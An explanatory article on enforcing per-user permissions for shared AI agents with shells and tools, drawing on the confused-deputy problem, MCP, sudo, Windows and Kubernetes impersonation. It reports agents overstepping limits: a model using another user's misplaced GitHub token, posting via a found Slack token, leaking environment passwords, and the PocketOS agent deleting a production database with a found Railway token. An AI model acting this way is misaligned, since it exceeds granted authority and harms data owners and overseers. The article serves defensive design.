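# Per-user access control for AI agents that use a shell and tools

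## Who is asking, who acts and who checks

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or use what. It matters when several people share a computer. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave the example of an airline whose agents use the same computer but need different permissions. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the whole passenger list for his own flights.

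*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes agents as AI models that work with computer systems on people's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. An agent that works for one person has to respect only that person's permissions, but an agent that serves a team has to respect each member's permissions and must not let one member use it to reach what only another may access.

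Suppose Alice and Bob work at the same company. Both may read the code repository, but only Alice may read the revenue database. They share one agent in a team channel, where both post requests and read the answers. The agent has three tools: a database client, a tool for the ticket system where the team tracks its work, and a shell, which runs text commands that can start any other program. Bob asks the agent for last quarter's revenue, which he isn't allowed to look up himself.

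### Identity and permission

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what they may do. Bob can prove that he is Bob and still have no access to the revenue database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gap between authentication and authorization is wider with agents, because knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action for the person behind it.

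A principal is a person, agent or program whose authority a system can represent and check. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder call it "the unit of accountability" and use "protection group" for a principal that several individuals use. A shared agent with a single account is close to a protection group. The database's log will show that the account ran a query, but not that Bob asked for it. The requester, the person whose message started the agent's current work, therefore needs a separate name from the principal that a service sees.

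An access-control list is a list of the principals that may use a resource. The list for the revenue database includes Alice but not Bob. If it also includes the agent's account, Bob may still get a revenue figure by asking the agent, even when the list works as designed.

The older alternative to a list is a capability, an unforgeable ticket that lets its holder use the thing it names. Modern services mostly use access tokens, which combine elements of both. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a service uses to identify the caller and determine what they may do. Its scope is the set of operations and resources it permits, for instance only reading the code repository. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, so it matters where an agent keeps them.

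Agents often reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. Its authorization rules build on OAuth, the common standard for issuing access tokens. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) notes that under these rules the service validates the token, outside the model. This is the easier case, because if the token names Bob, the revenue database can deny him access however the agent phrased the query.

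### How an agent acts

A language model cannot open a database. It produces text, and other software does the rest. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the sequence for the company's Claude models:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The application runs the operation.
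4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model either requests another operation or writes its answer.

The structured request is called a tool call, and the software around the model that receives and runs tool calls is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. One sentence from Bob can therefore lead to hundreds of actions that Bob never specified. The results also stay in the conversation, which the harness resends to the model with every new message.

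The harness looks like a good place for a check because it can inspect every tool call it runs. The information available to that check depends on the kind of tool. A typed tool has a named operation with named arguments. For example, Bolin prints the definition of a weather tool whose calls must contain a latitude and a longitude. A revenue tool could similarly have an operation called `get_revenue` with an argument for the quarter, and a rule could then let Alice call it and block Bob.

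Codex's shell tool is in the same list of definitions, and its only required input is a command. The input to Anthropic's *Bash tool* is also a single string of text. That string might be `ls *.py`, which lists some files. It might also install a package, write a new program or run that program, as three successive calls do in Anthropic's own example. A rule about who may call "the shell" covers all of these actions at once, which is a large part of why per-user checks are hard to apply to shells.

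Even for typed tools, somebody has to write the rule that decides which argument values are allowed. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks, before a call runs, whether its argument values are allowed. Using a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it as normal. A gate that compared the account with a list of verified ones blocked the same call.

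That gate would still treat Alice and Bob identically unless the operator supplied a different policy for each and the harness reliably selected the right one. The gate compares argument values with lists the operator wrote, and the only thing it takes from the surrounding context is a key that prevents repeated payments.

### What a shell command inherits

A process is a running program, and the operating-system account it runs under largely determines which files it may open. On Linux, the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses a number called the effective user ID to determine a process's permissions on shared resources, according to the manual page on process credentials that Arch Linux publishes. For files, the kernel uses a second number that normally has the same value. Neither number identifies the person who typed the request that led to the process.

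Credentials are usually kept in environment variables or credential files. An environment variable is a named piece of text that a process carries with it, such as `DATABASE_PASSWORD=...`. A credential file holds a password, key or token that a program reads when it needs to log in somewhere. When one process starts another, the child inherits a copy of its parent's environment, according to the Linux manual's *environ(7)*. It also normally runs under the same account, so it can usually read the same files. If the harness starts a shell, the shell starts a script, and the script starts a database program, the database program has the same access to credentials as the harness, unless somebody removed that access at one of those steps.

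With Anthropic's shell tool, the application keeps one shell process alive between tool calls, and the working directory, environment variables and any new files remain available to the next command. This is convenient for a developer working alone. But if the harness uses one session for a whole team, a password that a command loaded into the environment for Alice's request is still there when Bob's request arrives.

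A program has ambient authority when it can act merely because of where it runs, without presenting a grant for the particular action. Almost every ordinary program relies on ambient authority, which does little harm while the person at the keyboard owns the account.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard account of what goes wrong when the party asking and the party acting differ. It tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a commercial time-sharing company, in the 1970s. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could record statistics there on which language features people used. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned that file's name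 and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Nothing in this story malfunctioned, and Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler each time a new one appeared.

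Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but could not specify which to use when it opened a file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose, so that an attempt to write to the billing file under the customer's authority would fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some of the authority concerned things other than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. The customer would give the compiler a ticket that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. A customer who may not write to the billing file would have no such ticket for it.

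A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester that the requester isn't allowed to do. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives four conditions: the user lacks some privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents with a case very close to Bob's. An employee with no access to the personnel database types "show me all employee salaries", and the agent, which has access for administrative work, runs the query.

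The four conditions are a little too broad. Taken literally, they also cover the compiler's harmless writing of statistics. Customers had no right to access the statistics file, but the compiler wrote to it whenever a customer ran it, which was the purpose of its permission. A deputy that can do more than its users is often useful, and the trouble at Tymshare came from letting the customer choose the file. Bob's request is ambiguous in the same way. The company may be happy for everyone to know the quarterly total and object only to Bob browsing individual contracts. The two sets of permissions alone cannot settle that, so someone with authority over the data has to decide. Siu and colleagues hold that the agent should use the requester's permissions instead of its own. That would be the safe default here, but this position is disputed.

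The argument relies throughout on two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder. Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job needs. A compiler that could write only to the statistics file could not have overwritten the billing records. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should distrust schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If Bob loses access to the repository on Tuesday, the system must not let him in because he passed a check on Monday.

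Agents make both principles harder to apply. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the instruction "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site for managing code). The least privilege for that task is permission to open that one issue and comment on it, but nobody can know this until the person has typed the instruction, and the next message may need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that an agent chooses its steps as it works, that different ways of reaching the same goal need different permissions, and that a single action may have effects in several other services. A check on the first call can miss all of those effects.

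### What happens to Bob's request

If the database client logs in as Bob, the database refuses access, but the model still has a task to finish and a shell to use. If the shell's environment contains a database password that someone put there for Alice's reports, the model may well try the command-line client next, and the database will grant access because the password belongs to an authorized account.

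If the client always logs in as the agent, the database returns the figure on the first attempt. Some other component must then identify Bob as the requester and determine that he isn't allowed to see the figure.

Instructing the model to tell only Alice about revenue is a poor way to enforce access control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority when a prompt arrives. Dantuluri and Sundi built a runtime with one broad credential for everything and left the model to decide what was permissible. They then assumed that an attacker controlled the model, as can happen when an agent reads a document containing hostile instructions, and all four of their attacks succeeded. The experiment is weak evidence, since they wrote the baseline themselves and their company sells an authorization product. But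 the conclusion hardly depends on it, because anyone who can steer the model has the agent's full authority if the model's judgment is the only obstacle.

So the check belongs outside the model, but designers agree on little else. They differ over whether Bob's query should carry all of Bob's authority, part of it, the agent's authority, or that of a separate environment that belongs to Bob. They also differ over whether to check the query in the harness before the call runs, in the operating system when a process opens a file or a connection, or at the database when the query arrives.

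## Why a shell is harder to restrict per user than a service with its own login

The revenue figure Bob wants is in more than one place. Suppose Alice attached the quarterly report to a ticket in the finance project, which Bob can't open. The agent can look for the figure with its ticket tool or its shell. Bob, the model and the wording of his message are the same in both cases, so any difference in the outcome comes from which tool the agent uses.

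### Through the ticket system

In this example the ticket system has its own MCP server, which the harness contacts over the web. Bob logged in to it last week through OAuth, and the harness kept the access token he received. His question now sets off these steps:

1. The model writes a tool call with the operation `get_ticket` and the ticket's number.
2. The harness looks up who posted the message in the team channel, selects Bob's token and attaches it to the request.
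3. The MCP server checks that the token is genuine, is still valid and belongs to Bob.
4. The ticket system looks up who may open that ticket. Bob isn't on the list, so it returns an error.
5. The harness passes the error to the model, which can tell Bob that he lacks access or try something else.

MCP has strict rules for the second and third steps. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires a client to include its authorization in every web request, even within a single session. The Model Context Protocol (2026) revision requires a server to check that each token is specifically for that server, so a token that Bob obtained for his calendar won't work here.

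The weak point is the harness's choice of token. The ticket system cannot check who typed the message, so if the harness attaches Alice's token by mistake, the ticket system will return the report. But the harness makes this choice in a few lines of ordinary code that engineers can read and test, and the choice doesn't have to depend on anything the model writes.

### Through the shell

The model now has an error message and an unfinished task. It tries `psql`, the command-line client for the PostgreSQL database system, and writes a call to the shell tool:

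`psql -h db.internal -U reports -d revenue -c "SELECT sum(amount) FROM sales WHERE quarter = '2026Q3'"`

1. The harness passes this text to the shell, which runs under an operating-system account named `agent`.
2. The shell starts `psql`. The kernel checks whether `agent` may run that program. It may, and the new process also runs as `agent`.
3. `psql` needs a password. It finds one in the environment variable `PGPASSWORD` or in a file named `.pgpass`, the two places that Stacklok's *MCP vs CLI Tools* mentions in a similar example. An engineer put it there in the spring for Alice's weekly report.
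4. The database receives a login for its account `reports`, accepts the password and checks whether `reports` may read the sales table. It may.
5. The total goes back to the model, which posts it in the team channel.

The kernel correctly allowed `agent` to run `psql`, and the database correctly allowed `reports` to read the table. But neither check included Bob's identity. The harness had a record that the request came from him, but a command has no standard place for that information. An operator could set an environment variable such as `REQUESTER=bob`, but `psql` and the kernel would ignore it, and any later command could change it. The harness could also inspect the command before running it, but the text often doesn't show what the command will do.

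The revenue database and the ticket system each have their own login. But a service's login protects Alice's data from Bob only if Bob's requests use his own credential, and a program run in a shell usually uses the first credential it finds, which may not be his.

### The account and the credentials

One cause is that everyone's work runs under a single operating-system account, so the kernel can't distinguish Bob's requests from Alice's. But Bob also needed the stored password to get the figure, because `psql` would have failed at the third step without it. Even if the company had created an account for each person, Bob might still have found the password in a file that every account can read. Such files are common. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a study by the identity company Okta, examined the default configuration files of three popular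 programs for using AI models: Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. These files often hold long-lived keys for other services in plain text, and in all three programs the default permissions let any user of the machine read them.

Some credentials are harder to notice than a password in a file. Many command-line programs, including GitHub's `gh`, ask the user to log in once and store the login. Any command that runs under the same operating-system account can then use it without anyone having to find or enter a password. If Alice once logged in to `gh` on the agent's machine, the agent can act on GitHub as Alice while handling Bob's requests, for as long as the stored login works.

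Agents sometimes look for credentials they were not given. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's early 2026 report on how it tested the model, describes a case within the company. An employee asked the model to open a pull request (a proposal to merge a code change) on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. Instead of asking the employee to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced GitHub access token and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

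GitHub accepted that token as valid, and its records would presumably attribute the pull request to the token's owner. Nobody had attacked the model or asked it to break a rule. It was doing an ordinary task, lacked a login, and could search the machine.

In another case from the same pilot, the model had no tool for searching the company's knowledge base. It found a Slack token on the computer it was running on and used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, to post a question to a chatbot in a public channel from its user's Slack account. Anthropic notes that the model's permissions on that computer were deliberately broad. The account was the user's own this time, so the agent didn't use another person's authority, but the user hadn't asked it to post a public message in their name.

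These are anecdotes, and Anthropic gives no rate for them. An automated monitor that checked about a tenth of the model's actions in internal coding work also flagged occasional cases in which the model gathered tokens aggressively. The behavior has since appeared elsewhere. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords.

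### Files that no service guards

Bob might get the data without using the database. Suppose the agent ran Alice's weekly report yesterday and saved the result as `/work/revenue_q3.csv`. The database checked that query when it ran, but only the file's permissions protect the copy, and `agent` owns the file. When Bob asks his question, the model may list the directory, see a promising name and print the contents without logging in to the database or leaving an entry in its log.

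A service normally keeps its data behind an interface, where it can check each caller. Only the kernel controls access to a file on the agent's disk, so a report copied there would stay just as readable if every password were removed from the machine.

The agent's work leaves other material behind. A package manager caches what it downloads, a repository that the agent copied for Alice stays in its directory, and a shell may keep a history of commands, which can include a password if somebody typed one as an argument. Stacklok notes that after a `psql` command, the database's address, the user name and the database name may remain in the shell's history and logs. The next user's agent could use these details to locate the database, though it would need more to log in.

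The agent's own transcripts may be the most revealing of these leftovers, because they contain the results of earlier tool calls. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can talk to through WhatsApp, Slack and other chat apps, can run shell commands and saves its transcripts as files in its own directory. The OpenClaw security guide warns that any process or user with access to those files can read them. If Alice's revenue total is in yesterday's transcript, a text search for "revenue" could find it.

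Changes that one user's turn leaves on the machine can cause problems for another user, even if the two never use the agent at the same time. An operator who checks only whether two requests can run at once will miss these changes. The operator also has to check what Alice's turn changed and whether anything removed those changes before Bob's turn began.

### Why a session is not an authorization

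A natural fix is to give Alice and Bob separate sessions. A session is a continuing conversation or connection with an identifier, which the software uses to find the right history when the next message arrives. With separate sessions, the model no longer receives Alice's earlier questions and answers when it replies to Bob.

This is useful, but it only determines which conversation a message belongs to. Both conversations can still lead to the same shell, the same account and the same `.pgpass` file. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the session key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token", meaning that it directs messages to a conversation but doesn't control what the sender may access.

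Even a service with a login can let one user act as another if it treats a session identifier as proof of identity. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* lists this as a flaw in MCP servers. Someone who obtains the identifier of Alice's session can continue it as Alice. The paper recommends verifying on every request that the caller is the person who created the session, and ending the session when that person logs out or the access token expires. A server that checks Alice's identity only when the session starts is relying on a remembered check, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted in 1975.

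According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, the July 28, 2026 revision of MCP made the core of the protocol stateless, so a server no longer has to keep a session between requests. That removes much of the temptation to rely on session identifiers, but it doesn't help with the shell. Bright Security's remedy works because a web request can carry Bob's token along with the session identifier, so the server can compare the two. The harness forwards only the command to a shell, which therefore has nothing to compare.

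Per-user access is also harder to enforce in Bob and Alice's team channel, because they share one conversation and therefore one session identifier. The harness has to go by the author of each message, and even that can be ambiguous. If Alice asks for a report and Bob replies "yes, and add the revenue", someone has to decide whose permissions apply to the query that follows.

### What OpenClaw and Databricks tell their users

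In OpenClaw's trust model, everyone who can message an agent with tools "shares that agent's delegated tool authority". An earlier version of the OpenClaw guide says that giving each user a separate session and memory helps privacy but "does not convert a shared agent into per-user host authorization". If a shared agent has sensitive credentials or files, anyone allowed to message it may be able to extract them by asking for the right tool calls.

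By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands on its host without asking for approval, because its developers assume a single trusted operator. Agents outside a sandbox can also list, read and search every other agent's sessions, including other users' transcripts, unless an operator changes the setting. The developers close reports of "missing per-user authorization" without action if the reporter mistook the session key for a security check. A gateway is the central OpenClaw process that receives messages and routes them to agents. The developers recommend separate gateways for people who don't trust each other, and ideally separate operating-system accounts or machines as well.

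They do accept one kind of shared agent: a company team whose members trust each other can use one for business, on a dedicated machine and under a dedicated account. This arrangement doesn't solve Alice and Bob's problem, even though they seem to fit that description. Alice trusts Bob not to attack the machine or trick the agent, but the company hasn't given him access to the revenue database. Under OpenClaw's model, once the shared agent holds the database password, it can no longer give Alice access while denying it to Bob.

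Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, gives a similar warning about Omnigent, a beta product that starts with a proper login. Omnigent lets people run agent sessions on machines they register as hosts. According to Databricks' *Omnigent identity and access*, every request carries the user's Databricks identity, and a shared session shows who wrote each turn. A session is private until its owner shares it, and even workspace administrators don't have blanket access.

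Anyone the owner allows to edit a session can run shell commands and change files on the host through the agent. Databricks tells owners to grant this permission carefully and adds that an editor can also view the owner's other session chats. So if Alice registers her laptop as a host and lets Bob edit one session, Bob can run commands and change files on her laptop. The product can correctly record that Bob wrote the message, but nothing in Databricks' description suggests that the laptop treats his commands differently from hers.

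Both warnings make the companies' own products look less capable, so there is little reason to doubt them. They cover only two products, so they don't prove that nobody could build a shell with per-user permissions. But Omnigent shows that a good login doesn't automatically apply per-user restrictions in the shell.

### If the command carries Bob's own token

The best objection to this account came from a debate mostly about cost. In late February 2026, "MCP is dead. Long live the CLI" reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News. A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program operated by typing commands, such as `psql` or `gh`. The post argued that models already know how to use these programs and that MCP is an unnecessary layer. Stacklok, which sells an MCP platform, concedes part of the argument. It cites a benchmark by the company Scalekit in which GitHub tasks cost about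 $3.20 per 10,000 operations with a CLI and $55.20 with MCP, largely because MCP loaded the descriptions of all its tools into the model's input, even those the model didn't need.

Several defenders of MCP replied that the critics had forgotten about credentials. In *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (chrlschn.dev, 2026), software developer Charles Chen distinguishes local MCP servers from central ones. A local server runs on the agent's own machine, and Chen sees little reason to prefer it to a simple CLI. A central server runs elsewhere and holds the keys for other services, and each developer logs in to it through OAuth. When an engineer leaves, the company only has to revoke one login, because the engineer never had the other keys. Traub makes the same case in *Missing from the MCP debate*, written for Amazon's cloud division AWS. In Traub's example, a contractor's company account closes on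 Friday, but three agents on the contractor's laptop keep using their stored keys.

A reader called samz told Traub that the problem is key management and has nothing to do with CLIs. A CLI is only a client for a service's interface. If the service issues short-lived tokens and checks them on each call, closing the contractor's account stops the CLI just as it would stop an MCP client. Traub largely agreed and said the real question is "where do you manage your credentials."

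Samz is right, and the point applies to Bob. Suppose the harness starts a fresh process for his request, gives it a short-lived token that names Bob, and makes no other credential available. A command to the ticket system's CLI then carries the same token that the MCP request carried, so the ticket system checks the same list and returns the same refusal. The kernel still has no record of Bob, but it doesn't need one for this check. Per-user control is therefore possible with a shell when the command calls a well-designed service with the requester's own token.

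That example depends largely on the agent having no other credential available, and a case from April 2026 shows what can happen when it has one. PocketOS makes software for rental businesses and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Someone at PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step. It found a Railway token in a file on the user's machine and used `curl` to request deletion of the volume, which held the production database.

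Railway's service checked the token, found it valid, and accepted it just as it would have accepted one from a CLI or an automated script. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and its founder, Jer Crane, said that nothing in Railway's process warned them that it could also delete production data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest access Railway offers and admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed. The two companies had opposing interests in the dispute, so their agreement on this point is good evidence.

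The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later recovered all the data, and it now delays deletions through that interface by 48 hours, as it already did in its dashboard. The delay makes such a mistake reversible, but it wouldn't have helped if the agent had read confidential records instead of deleting them.

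The steps in the PocketOS case would also let one user reach another's data, although that didn't happen there. If Bob's token doesn't work and the agent finds Alice's in a nearby file and uses it, the service will accept it as valid. An operator could avoid this by keeping credentials out of the shell altogether. Giving Bob's command the correct token isn't enough, because the agent can still read Alice's.

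Bob's token also doesn't restrict access to local files. Holding the token doesn't change whether a process can read `/work/revenue_q3.csv`, because reading a local file doesn't involve a service that could check the token and refuse.

Some services can't issue a token for Bob at all. Traub complains of a "credential zoo" in which some systems use OAuth, others long-lived keys, and others a single user name and password, and has yet to see an organization with none of this. An old customer database with one administrator password can't distinguish Bob from Alice, whichever program connects to it. Samz acknowledges this too, and recommends a central vault, which his company Apideck makes, to hold the credentials and supply them when a command runs. A vault can control whether the shared password is released for Bob's request, but after that the database still checks one account for everyone.

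The last gap is the long-lived shell, which carries Alice's environment over to Bob's commands. Having the token expire after an hour shortens the exposure, but an agent can use the token well within that time. Starting a new process for each request clears the environment, but doesn't remove a token that a CLI has saved to a file under `agent`'s home directory. The MCP specification warns about attackers who obtain tokens that a client has stored, but here Bob's process already has permission to read the file.

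### An MCP server with one shared key

The same reasoning weakens some defenses of MCP. A local MCP server is a program that the harness starts on the same machine. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that such servers should take their credentials from the environment instead of using MCP's authorization rules. `psql` got its password the same way. Winterford and colleagues show a local server for GitHub that stops with an error if its configuration file doesn't contain an access token. If the file does contain one, the server uses that token for every request from the harness, whether Alice or Bob made the original request.

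Moving a shared key to a central server keeps it off the agent's disk, where Bob could reach it with a shell command, but does not by itself restore per-user control. Stacklok contrasts the `psql` command with an MCP tool called `query_user`, which takes a user's number. The MCP server holds the database password, checks that the request has the right form and runs the query under an account with few privileges. The database still receives every query from that one account, and the server's check confirms only that 123 is a number, not that Bob may see customer 123.

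Stacklok recommends in the same article that each user log in to the MCP server separately, so the server can at least identify Bob. Someone still has to write a rule in the MCP server for which customers or tables he may see, duplicating the permissions the database would have applied if Bob had logged in there. Without that rule, the server, like Tymshare's compiler, has a privilege its callers lack and no instructions about when to use it for them.

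For access control, it is therefore more useful to ask whose name the last system in the chain receives than whether the agent uses a CLI or MCP. If an MCP server uses a shared key, its log may record that Bob asked, but the database's log will show the same service account for his query and for Alice's. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?* reports that Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who contributes to MCP, said of MCP and CLIs at a 2026 developer conference that "you clearly want both", though he was talking mainly about efficiency and design.

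## The view that the agent should act as the person who asked

One way to handle Bob's question is to have the agent act as Bob while it works on the answer. Each service then gives the agent all of Bob's permissions and may not be able to distinguish it from him. This is called impersonation, and its main advantage is that it reuses access rules the company already maintains. The company has already decided that Alice may read the revenue database and Bob may not, and it updates these rules when people change jobs. An agent with its own permissions needs a second set of rules, which can become inconsistent with the first. An agent that acts as the requester also loses access whenever the requester does, as long as each service looks up the user's permissions at every request.

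In May 2026, Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, described Skipper, an internal agent that works this way. Employees ask Skipper questions in plain English, and it writes and runs the database queries. Everything it does "runs as the calling user", so an employee who can't read a table can't get Skipper to read it either. If an employee shares a saved query with a colleague, Cloudflare checks the colleague's access when the colleague opens it, because group memberships may have changed since the employee saved it.

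One version of Skipper lets the model write small JavaScript programs that call its tools, which makes it a little like a shell. The operator doesn't have to predict what each program will do, because the data is behind a query engine that checks the user.

Nasi and Leone make the same case for Databricks' products in *Governing AI agents at scale with Unity Catalog*. In those products, an agent receives the user's data permissions "in real time". Both accounts come from the companies that built the systems, and neither reports an attempt to break one. But the basic argument is sound for any data behind a service that identifies its users. Older systems show that it's harder to apply to a shell.

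### How Windows lets a service become its client

Operating systems dealt with a version of this problem long before AI agents. A file server, for example, opens files for many people and must not show one person's files to another. Microsoft's *Impersonation*, written for Windows 2000, describes how Windows handles this. A service starts with a primary token, which records its account, groups and privileges. When a client connects, the service gives the job to a new thread (one strand of work inside a process) and attaches an impersonation token, which describes the client. Windows checks that thread's requests against the client's permissions, and the thread returns to the service's identity afterwards. Both tokens are operating system records, unlike the access tokens that programs send to web services.

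Microsoft's *SECURITY_IMPERSONATION_LEVEL enumeration (winnt.h)* defines four levels:

- **Anonymous:** the service can neither identify nor impersonate the client.
- **Identification:** the service can learn who the client is and make its own access decisions, but can't act as the client.
- **Impersonation:** the service can act as the client on its own machine.
- **Delegation:** the service can also act as the client on other machines.

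The client program chooses the level when it connects. Delegation also requires administrators to have enabled it for both the user's account and the service's. At the impersonation level, a harness could open Bob's files on the machine where it runs but couldn't log in as him to a revenue database on another server.

On Windows, a shell started while impersonating a user may not run as that user. Windows attaches the impersonation token to a thread, but a new process normally takes its identity from the process that started it. Microsoft's *Spawn a process that runs under the context of the impersonated user* explains that if a web application impersonates a user and then starts a program in the usual way, the program runs under the web server's account. A harness that made this mistake would impersonate Bob but run his command with the harness's own authority.

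To avoid this, the harness has to convert Bob's impersonation token into a primary token and start the shell with `CreateProcessAsUser`. That shell can open Bob's local files, but Microsoft warns that it may not reach network resources unless it has his credentials. The harness could instead log Bob on with his password, but it would then have to handle every user's password.

### Switching accounts on Unix

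On Unix systems, including Linux, a process has a real user ID, which determines who owns it, and an effective user ID, which the kernel uses for most permission checks. A set-user-ID (setuid) program normally runs with the effective user ID of the program file's owner, whoever starts it. *credentials(7)* explains that such a program can switch back and forth between the identity of the file's owner and that of the user who started it.

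A set-user-ID program gives whoever runs it the owner's authority, which by itself is the opposite of acting as the requester. Tymshare's compiler gave customers the company's authority in much the same way. But a set-user-ID program owned by root, the account with full control of the machine, can then switch to any other user. `sudo` and suEXEC work this way.

`sudo` lets a permitted user run a command as another user. A harness could start Bob's query with `sudo -u bob psql`, and an administrator's policy would determine which accounts the harness may switch to. `sudo` can't check who posted in the team channel, so the administrator has to trust the harness to choose Bob's account.

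The harness therefore needs an account that the shell never uses. If both run as `agent`, and `agent` may become `alice` or `bob`, the model can type `sudo -u alice` while working for Bob. If Bob's commands start as `bob` instead, and the policy doesn't let `bob` become `alice`, that command fails.

`sudo` checks only the command it starts. *sudo(8)* warns that if this command is a shell, `sudo` doesn't apply its policy to commands the user runs from that shell, and by default doesn't log them. The kernel still applies Bob's file permissions to those commands. `sudo` also fails in containers (isolated environments for running programs) that set the Linux "no new privileges" flag, so the operator has to start the shell under Bob's account from the beginning.

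suEXEC is stricter. The Apache web server uses it to run small programs under accounts other than its own, and only the web server's account may call it. According to Apache's *suEXEC Support*, it makes 20 checks before it runs anything. Among other things, it refuses to become root, and it requires that the target user own the program and that nobody else be able to change it. It also removes every environment variable that isn't on a list of safe ones, which would normally get rid of a leftover `PGPASSWORD`.

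However, suEXEC chooses the account from the administrator's configuration or the home directory named in the web address, not according to who is visiting the website. If Bob visits a page that runs Alice's program, the program runs as Alice. A harness could copy suEXEC's checks, but it would need to choose the account differently.

Once a shell runs as `bob`, it can read Bob's files, use the logins he has saved there, and open anything that every account can read. It can't open Alice's private files. Running as `bob` also doesn't by itself give it access to a database on another server, which still requires a password or token.

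### GitLab tokens and Kubernetes headers

Web services also support impersonation. GitLab's *User tokens API* describes impersonation tokens, which belong to a named user but can only be created by an administrator. The administrator sets the token's scope and expiry date. Within that scope, whoever holds the token can make requests and read or change code as that user. The token doesn't appear on the user's profile settings page, so Bob might not notice that one exists.

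The administrator chooses the identity once, when creating the token. After that, anyone who gets a copy can act as that user. A shell that holds only Bob's token can access what Bob can access on GitLab, but the token doesn't affect which local files the shell can access. A harness that created these tokens itself would need administrator access to GitLab, which is much more dangerous than any token it would issue.

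Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, instead lets the caller choose an identity for each request. The caller adds a header, a labeled line at the top of a web request, such as `Impersonate-User: bob`. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* gives the order of the checks:

1. The server authenticates the caller, here the harness, by its own credential.
2. The server checks that the harness may impersonate Bob.
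3. The server replaces the harness's identity with Bob's.
4. The server checks whether Bob may do what the request asks.

An example in the documentation shows how much power this gives the caller. A user named clark tries to clear the workloads from a machine, and the server rejects the request. He repeats the command with `--as=superman` and the name of an administrators' group, and it works. A model with a shell could do the same if the shell held the harness's credential.

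A safer design puts a proxy, a program that forwards requests, between the shell and Kubernetes. Tailscale's *Configure Kubernetes RBAC for the API server proxy* describes one that sets the header from the caller's authenticated login. For a shared agent, the proxy would have to distinguish Bob's shell from Alice's, because a single login for the agent's machine would again give both the same identity.

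Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) notes that the project's developers strongly discouraged the use of the original form of impersonation in automated controllers, because permission to impersonate someone allowed every action that person could take. A newer form, on by default in version 1.36, also lets an administrator limit which actions are allowed. The server still falls back on the old permission if an account has it, so the limits work only if someone removes that permission.

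### Mattermost's rules for a shared channel

None of these mechanisms establishes who is asking when several people write in one conversation. Mattermost, a team chat product, has unusually detailed rules for that. Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling* defines four roles for each tool call in a channel:

- **Initiator:** the person who triggered the agent, for instance by mentioning it in a message.
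- **Approver:** the person who may accept or reject the call, who is always the initiator.
- **Executor:** the identity that runs the call, which is also the initiator's.
- **Observer:** anyone else who can read the channel.

If Alice asks for a ticket, the agent uses Alice's token for the ticket system, and its searches within Mattermost return only what she is allowed to see. Bob may get different results if he asks the same question. The agent posts the answer from its own bot account, but doesn't use that account's credentials to run outside tools.

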